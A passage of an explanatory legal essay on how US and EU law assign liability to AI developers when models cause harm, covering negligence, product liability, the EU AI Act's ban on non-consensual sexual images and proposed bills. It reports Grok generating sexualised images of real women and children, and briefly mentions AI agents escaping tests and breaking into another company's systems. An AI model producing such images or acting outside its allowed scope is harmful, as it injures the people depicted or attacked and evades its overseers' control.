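The payroll firm may have a claim even though it never dealt with the AI company, since courts in many states let injured bystanders sue over defective products. But judges become cautious when there are many possible victims and criminals come between them and the maker. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gunmakers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because the makers were far removed from the criminals and had little ability to control them. That reasoning is weaker against a company that hosts its model, because it has more control over who uses the model and how.

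California law distinguishes between creating a risk and failing to protect someone from a risk that another person created. Liability for failing to protect usually requires a special relationship. The Tumbler Ridge families allege both kinds of wrong. According to Michigan Public (2026), they claim that OpenAI did not alert the police and that it gave the shooter a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT. The defect claim is better suited to avoiding the special-relationship requirement because it concerns what the company supplied.

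Victims further removed from the product will have more trouble. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence claims against social media companies over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

The payroll firm has another problem, unrelated to AI, because negligence and product liability mainly protect people from injury and property from damage. Courts usually do not award damages in negligence for purely financial losses to someone with no connection to the defendant. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), for example, the California Supreme Court barred claims by local businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents away. If the subscriber only copied records and caused the firm to spend money responding, the firm might lose on this ground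 however careless the company had been. A patient hurt by an attack on a hospital would not face this problem.

### Is the model's answer protected speech?

AI companies can also argue that the First Amendment protects what their models write. In *Garcia*, Conway declined to hold, at such an early stage of the case, that a chatbot's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls her analysis "cursory" and notes that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. Goldman thinks strings of words are obviously speech. He is probably right, but courts do not protect all speech from all liability, so a judge would still have to decide whether the First Amendment protected a particular answer.

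The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) can be cited both for and against treating an AI model's output as a product. Two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms that turned out to be poisonous. The court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software might be similar. A chatbot's advice to a lonely teenager is more like the book, while working attack code is more like the charts because the damage comes from running it, not from persuading anyone.

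In *Raine*, OpenAI has also invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. Henderson and colleagues conclude that whether it covers an AI system depends on technical details of the system's design. A search tool that quotes web pages has a plausible claim to protection, but a model that writes a new attack has a much weaker one, since the company's own system produced the text.

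### Open weights

A developer that releases its weights can no longer take most of the precautions in the table above. It can argue that it should not be liable for omitting them, particularly if the user removed the model's refusals before committing the crime. Product law often excuses a maker when someone substantially alters the product, but usually not if the alteration was foreseeable. Developers know that people remove safeguards from open models.

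The dispute would therefore centre on the decision to release. A victim could argue that the developer should have filtered dangerous material from the training data, or offered the model only as a hosted service. Filtering is a realistic alternative for some biological knowledge but not for attack skills. Any model could be hosted, but this would end the benefits of open release, including privacy and independent research, and a court would have to weigh their loss. A developer that only publishes its weights also has a good defence to the second kind of component claim in *Garcia*, because it takes no part in building the finished product.

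### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

In the calculation above, a company that adopts the first two precautions still contributes to 40 break-ins a year, which cost victims $8 million. It pays for none of them under negligence but would pay for all of them under strict liability, which would give it a reason to try to invent a better precaution. A victim suing for negligence could hardly prove that the company was careless for failing to invent one.

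The law professor Gabriel Weil bases his argument on this weakness in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Nobody knows how to make the most advanced systems reliably safe, so a developer can follow the best available practice and still cause a disaster. Weil would treat training and deploying such systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, where the person who creates the risk pays for the harm however careful they were. Victims of an unintended capability would then not have to show what the developer should have done differently.

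Weil's second proposal concerns disasters too large for any company to pay for. A developer has little financial reason to worry about damage beyond what would bankrupt it. Weil would therefore let courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, and he supports requiring developers to carry insurance. However, courts normally award punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. An award that reflected a small chance of killing millions would far exceed that ratio.

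Existing strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities also probably would not cover ordinary chatbots. Such an activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use, whereas using AI is very common. Weil's argument is stronger for training the most capable models, which only a few companies do, but a court would still need convincing evidence that the risk remains high despite reasonable care.

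Here too, making developers pay for every misuse could drive useful models off the market. Governments could respond by subsidising valuable research directly, which would be better than leaving accident victims to bear the cost. But nobody has promised such subsidies, and open-weight developers, who may earn nothing from a download, would probably stop releasing capable models. Henderson and colleagues reject both broad immunity and broad liability, and prefer rules that encourage investment in specific safety measures. Negligence already encourages much of this investment where known safeguards can reduce everyday misuse. Weil's case is strongest for severe physical harm from an ability that no known safeguard could have contained.

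## What have legislators proposed or enacted in place of purpose?

Legislators have mostly kept purpose as one ground for holding a developer responsible and added a second, which depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and what the developer did to prevent it. The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026, uses both grounds. A new EU law on defective products, which applies from 9 December, gives purpose much less weight. In the United States, Congress has not passed the broadest proposal, and California's governor vetoed an ambitious state bill in 2024.

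### Why the EU AI Act could not rely on intended purpose

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that sorted systems mainly by intended purpose. Software for screening job applicants was high-risk, for example, while software for recommending films was not. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Providers therefore have considerable influence over how regulators classify their products.

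General-purpose models did not fit this scheme. An employer could use a chatbot to screen applicants even if its developer had never mentioned hiring. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, lawmakers wrote a separate chapter for general-purpose models, rather than treating them all as high-risk because of what customers might do with them or leaving them all out because their developers had listed no risky purpose. The provision on the Act's scope, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists these models separately from AI systems.

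The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025 and sorts models by capability. Developers of the most capable models must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If the company in the running example had trained a model that large, it would have had to test for attack skills whether or not it intended the model to have them. The Commission can fine a company that fails to meet these duties, but the payroll firm would receive none of the money.

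Intended purpose still largely decides whether a finished system is high-risk. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, draft Commission guidance makes classification a matter of "substance, not presentation", which should make it harder for a company to avoid the rules by describing its product vaguely. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed most high-risk obligations until December 2027 or August 2028. It also contains the new ban.

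### Grok and the undressed photographs

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In August 2025 xAI gave it a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, according to TechSpot. In late December, X users began posting short written requests for Grok to edit photographs of real women and children to remove their clothes, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Grok generated the images and posted them publicly.

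Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to estimates by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* says this took place over nine days.

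The Center also made a broader estimate from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* put the rate at 190 a minute and reported that an estimated 23,000 of the images showed children.

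The figure for children is less precise than the total. It is about 0.5% of all the images, so it must be based on roughly 100 pictures in the sample, and sampling error alone could have shifted it by a fifth in either direction. Even the low end would be around 18,000 images. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gives some independent support for the overall pattern. Of the more than 20,000 images it analyzed, 53% contained people wearing very little, and most of those people appeared to be women.

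X blamed its users, with a spokesperson saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 14 January X restricted the feature, though Engadget cited reports that the separate Grok app was still digitally undressing people. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that a Wired investigation had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Instructions for getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. By then, SpaceX, xAI's parent company, had told investors that legal risks connected with Grok could exceed €460 million.

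European lawmakers reached a political deal on 11 March 2026 to ban non-consensual intimate deepfakes made with AI, which The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* called direct fallout from the scandal. Parliament gave final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release.

### Two ways to break the EU ban

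The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A provider violates the ban by putting such a system on the EU market in either of two situations.

The purpose limb applies when generating this material is "the intended purpose of the AI system". This is an ordinary design-purpose test, and it covers apps that companies sell for undressing people.

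The safeguards limb applies regardless of the provider's purpose. It covers a system only if the forbidden output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, capabilities or features, and users can get that output without significant technical modification. The system must also lack "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" that reliably prevent the output and correct observed or reported misuse.

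The regulation's recitals, which explain the text but are not binding, add that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. They mention cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. They state that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to make such images. The offence is releasing a system that has this ability but lacks proper safeguards.

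Lawmakers kept a pure purpose test for users. A user breaks the ban only by using the system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, so an accidental result does not count. This makes sense because a user who types a request nearly always has a purpose, while the developer of a general-purpose model may have had no purpose concerning that request.

The ban did not apply in January 2026, so the Commission cannot use it to punish what Grok did then. The table shows the probable outcome if the ban had applied.

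| Part of the ban | Grok in early January 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limb: the forbidden images are the intended purpose | Spicy Mode was for sexual content, but sexual content need not show real people, and X said it acted against illegal images | Probably not |
| Safeguards limb: the output is foreseeable | Apps for undressing people had existed for years, and xAI had added both a sexual mode and photo editing | Yes |
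| Safeguards limb: ordinary users can reproduce it | They did so many times a minute with short prompts | Yes |
| Safeguards limb: adequate safeguards are missing | Grok kept posting the images for about two weeks before X restricted the feature | Yes |

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's own X account that looked like a confession: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". A regulator should be careful with that post and give more weight to the images themselves, because a chatbot can produce an apology without anyone at the company having decided to make one.

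Not all of the 3 million images would have been illegal. The Center's count of sexualised images did not follow the ban's legal definition, which does not cover a bikini picture of an adult unless it shows intimate parts or sexual activity. But the safeguards limb requires only a forbidden output that users can reproduce.

After 14 January the case is harder to judge. A restriction that a few determined people can defeat may still be adequate. But under the recitals, providers should take account of foreseeable ways around their safeguards and correct those that people report. A provider that does nothing when instructions for bypassing its filter are public will have trouble defending the filter as adequate.

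### Will anyone enforce it?

The maximum fine under the EU AI Act ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The EU text treats missing safeguards as part of the violation, so a regulator will probably have to show which safeguards were missing, whereas the UK's offence of supplying nudification tools makes the defendant prove that it took all reasonable steps.

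National authorities will enforce much of the ban. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that, in the week before it took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. Such gaps matter more for small nudification apps than for Grok, because the regulation gives the Commission powers over AI systems built into very large online platforms.

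The Commission was already investigating Grok under the Digital Services Act, which requires only the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, questions whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of those it has, and thinks the Act should have helped to prevent the scandal. She has a point about X, but the Act's risk duties would not have applied to a small company selling an undressing app, whereas the new ban covers both.

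The digital rights network EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers should not have agreed to the package containing the ban, because it reopened key parts of the AI Act before those parts had started to apply. EDRi objects to what was passed with the ban, since the same regulation delayed most of the rules for high-risk systems.

### Could the same test cover computer attacks?

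The ban would not help the payroll firm in the running example, but a legislature could write a similar one for attack code. The purpose limb would not apply, because the company sold its model for chat and coding. Under the safeguards limb, the researchers' finding would show that users could reproduce the output without modifying the model. The case would then depend on whether the company's filter matched the best available and whether the company had fixed any bypass reported to it, neither of which matters under the rule in *Cox*.

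Such a law would be harder to write, however, because security testers need working attack code, whereas a provider can block requests for non-consensual sexual images without losing much. A legislature would have to say how carefully a company must check that a tester has the network owner's permission before supplying the code.

A developer that publishes only a model's weights may fall outside the ban, because the AI Act treats a model as a component of an AI system, not a system in itself. If the developer also supplies software that lets people use the model, the ban can apply, but under the recitals, open release is a factor in deciding which corrections are reasonable. Retraining an image model on nude photographs is probably a significant technical modification, which the original developer would not be responsible for. Removing a refusal by changing one setting probably isn't significant,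 and the text doesn't settle the wide range of cases in between.

### Defective software under the Product Liability Directive

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, while the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, lets victims claim compensation. It covers products, including software, placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Liability is strict, but the victim must show that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

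Under the Directive, a court deciding what safety people can expect considers several things, including a product's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable use. The recitals, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, extend foreseeable use to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a child playing with a machine. A manufacturer cannot make a dangerous product safe by listing every possible side effect in the instructions, or use its terms of service to exclude liability to the victim.

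The Directive deals with unintended abilities more directly than any of the older rules. A court must consider the effect of a product's "ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after its release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

The wording on continued learning fits an agent that stores lessons from earlier jobs and starts behaving differently. It fits the running example less well, because the ability was there from the start. But the general test of expected safety does not require surprising behaviour to have appeared later, and it would be strange to excuse a manufacturer because the behaviour was present from the beginning.

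### What if nobody could have found the defect?

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This standard is objective, like the expert-knowledge standard in *Borel*, so a company cannot use its own failure to test as a defense.

In the running example, the company could probably have found the ability before launch by using the outside researchers' method, unless they had invented a new technique. The relevant period also lasts as long as the product remains within the manufacturer's control, so a company that hosts its model could hardly use this defence for a break-in that happened after the researchers had told it about the ability.

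The Directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The recitals give the example of a victim having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can rebut either presumption.

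The ban on sexual images may also help victims prove that a product was defective. A court must presume a defect if a product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. A woman with a medically recognised psychological injury from a fake nude could argue that Grok failed to meet such a requirement, though no court has decided whether the ban counts as one.

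### Who the Directive leaves out

The payroll firm would lose under the Directive because it is a company, and only natural persons can be compensated. The Directive also doesn't cover data that people use for professional purposes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money. A customer whose agent makes a disastrous payment would therefore need another legal claim to recover the money.

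A patient injured in a cyberattack on a hospital would have suffered damage that qualifies for compensation, but might not be able to show that the model was defective. The recitals' explanation of reasonably foreseeable use refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and breaking into a hospital's network is not lawful. That passage concerns the presumption for obvious malfunctions, so a court could interpret "reasonably foreseeable use" more broadly elsewhere. If the court did find the model defective, the attacker's crime would not reduce the developer's liability.

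The Directive is much better suited to harm that nobody intended. Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to tidy a home computer and the agent deletes another family member's photographs. Tidying files is a lawful and foreseeable use, and people don't expect it to delete someone else's photographs. The family member does not have to prove that anyone had a guilty mind.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, so a student who publishes a model as a hobby is probably exempt. The exemption probably doesn't cover a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services, because the Directive treats free supply in the course of business as putting a product on the market. Anyone who substantially modifies a model outside the original developer's control and then supplies it also becomes a manufacturer.

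Member states have to write the Directive into national law. Austria had not done so by 4 December, and Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Directives do not normally give one private party rights against another until a state has passed such a law, so victims in Austria may have to wait to rely on this one.

### The AI liability law that Europe dropped

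In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have covered businesses and financial losses as well as injured people, so it might have helped the payroll firm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

The European Parliament debated the withdrawal again in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members wanted a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that if a phone charger explodes, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had led work on the amended AI Act, answered that the Act already gave Europe a full rulebook.

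Both arguments are incomplete. An exploding charger is like the agent that deletes the photographs because it injures someone who was using it normally, whereas in the original example a criminal had to defeat the company's safeguards. Kokalari is right that the AI Act contains many duties, but the Act is mainly regulatory and does not give an injured person a general right to compensation.

Van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover testing and development. Jahangir (2026) observes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents in which agents escaped from tests make this a practical concern. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer has a defence if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A developer whose unreleased model attacks another company's computers during a test could try to use that defence, although testing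 a model might sometimes count as putting it into service.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Stanciuc reports that Altman raised the idea after OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer. Liability would depend on what a model can do, not on what its developer wanted. Without a testing requirement, the framework could discourage developers from looking for such abilities, as rules based on a developer's knowledge do.

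### Federal bills in the United States

The AI LEAD Act would create a US federal product-liability claim. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025 after parents had testified about children who died following conversations with chatbots. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* presents the bill as a way to hold companies accountable while letting them keep developing useful systems.

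According to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk, the bill would let a victim sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise, or selling a product that was dangerous when it left the developer's hands. None of these claims requires proof that the developer intended the harm. The bill also treats a breach of a safety law as a defect and would make it harder to argue that a danger was obvious to a child. If a deployer made a major change without permission, the bill would limit the developer's strict liability, which could protect developers of open weights from some claims over retrained copies.

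Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue, according to a summary on Mondaq. The payroll firm might again be unable to sue because it is a business. The federal rules would override state law only where the two conflict (Leake Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*), so the firm could still bring a state negligence claim.

Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* supports the bill, arguing that companies should be responsible for the AI products they make. The Mondaq summary raises the concern that the bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law even if the harm happened earlier, so a developer could be liable under a rule that did not exist when it designed its product. Congress could remove that provision without weakening the incentive to make future products safer.

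Two more senators cosponsored the bill in March 2026, but the latest action listed on WTFVote's *AI LEAD Act* page is the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would move the law in the opposite direction by protecting developers from civil claims over mistakes that happen when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their products for clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how the model works and where it fails. That information can help a doctor judge when to trust the model, but it does not help a hacker's victim. The bill would not protect the company in the running example, because its subscriber was not serving a client.

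The law firm Steptoe's (2026) list of selected federal AI bills, dated 3 August, included only one that had become law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. That Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It covers publishing and hosting images, so it does not apply to a company that only makes the tool used to generate them.

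### What the states have tried

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the bill did not become law. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against "causing or materially enabling a critical harm", which included mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure doing at least $500 million of damage. Because of the words "materially enabling", this duty would have covered harm done by someone else who misused a model's abilities. The payroll break-in would have been far too small to qualify as a critical harm.

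Choi (2024), in *Shifting the focus of AI liability from the systems to the builders*, welcomed the bill because a negligence rule focuses on the people who create and manage a system. He added that courts could allow negligence claims without waiting for legislation. Technology leaders opposed the bill, and developers of open models worried that they would be held responsible for copies other people had modified. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their cost and computing power even when they were used for harmless tasks. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not create a general duty of care to victims.

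State laws on sexual images vary in how much they depend on purpose. A 2025 Tennessee law punishes people who knowingly make, possess or distribute software specifically designed to create AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This design-purpose test would not cover a general-purpose image model. California's AB 621, signed in October 2025, lets a victim sue someone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids the making or sharing of fake sexual images. A developer that consciously ignored large numbers of such images could be reckless without wanting any of them, so the California law is more likely to cover a case like Grok.

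### A negligence rule for copyright

Copyright law could also replace purpose with reasonable care. In *The Law of Copyright Accidents*, the law professor Oren Bracha explains that someone who accidentally infringes a copyright can be liable however careful they were, whereas someone who accidentally kills another person is normally liable only if they were negligent. Bracha favours a negligence approach, beginning with the economist Ronald Coase's point that protecting one side from harm harms the other, so the law should try to avoid the more serious harm.

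His comparison is about people who infringe copyright themselves, but the same reasoning could apply to secondary liability. A court would then weigh the burden of a filter, including the lawful pictures it blocked, against the infringement it would prevent, much as Learned Hand weighed precautions in *Carroll Towing*.

A negligence standard would help developers accused of direct copyright infringement, who can now be liable despite taking every precaution, but it would hurt developers whose users infringe, because *Cox* does not require even an inexpensive filter. Congress would have to amend the statute to adopt this standard, since *Cox* also leaves little room for Posner's similar cost test.

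Under negligence, staying in contact with users and updating the model would count in a developer's favour. Anderson argues, however, that a developer with such a relationship could lose the protection of the staple-article rule. *Cox* has reduced that risk.

Goodyear, another scholar, has proposed making the AI itself the legal infringer and holding its producer secondarily liable under a "notice and revise" standard. A reply in *AI and Copyright Law*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, calls this "unnecessarily tortuous and possibly self-defeating". The criticism seems fair because Congress could require a developer to respond to notices without treating its software as a person.

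### Comparing the replacements

| Rule and status | What triggers it | Do safeguards protect the developer? | Effect on open weights | Reason to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on sexual images, in force | Intended purpose, or a foreseeable output without adequate safeguards | Yes, unless the forbidden images are the intended purpose | Weights alone may be outside the ban | Strong, because not knowing of a foreseeable output is no excuse |
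| Product Liability Directive, applies from 9 December 2026 | A product less safe than people can expect | They help show that the product is safe, but care alone is no defence | Exempt only if the supply is non-commercial | Strong, because only defects nobody could discover are excused |
| AI LEAD Act, in committee when last listed | Careless or dangerous design, poor warnings or a broken promise | Often, but not against every claim | Less strict liability for unauthorised major changes | Strong |
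| RISE Act, a bill that would limit liability | Protects developers that publish information about their models | Publishing the information matters more | A developer could qualify by publishing the documents | Weak, because a developer can publish only the flaws it knows about |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed | Lack of reasonable care against catastrophic harm | Yes, if they are reasonable | Would have covered some modified copies | Strong |
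| Negligence for secondary copyright liability, an academic idea | Leaving out a precaution worth its cost | Yes | Depends on which precautions were possible before release | Strong |

Developers can fairly object, as Breyer did in defending the Betamax rule, that the outcomes of legal tests like these are hard to predict. This uncertainty hurts small companies most, because they cannot afford experts to rebut the other side's. Regulators could reduce it by publishing technical tests that a safeguard must pass, though a company might then build a filter that passed them but worked badly against real users.

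Victims' advocates have the opposite worry, that a developer will meet the standard and the victim will get no compensation. This could happen under the EU ban and under negligence, since neither requires safeguards to work every time. Strict liability under the Product Liability Directive goes further, but it covers only certain kinds of damage and does not compensate businesses. No law now in force in the EU or the United States combines strict liability for AI models with compensation for a business like the payroll firm.
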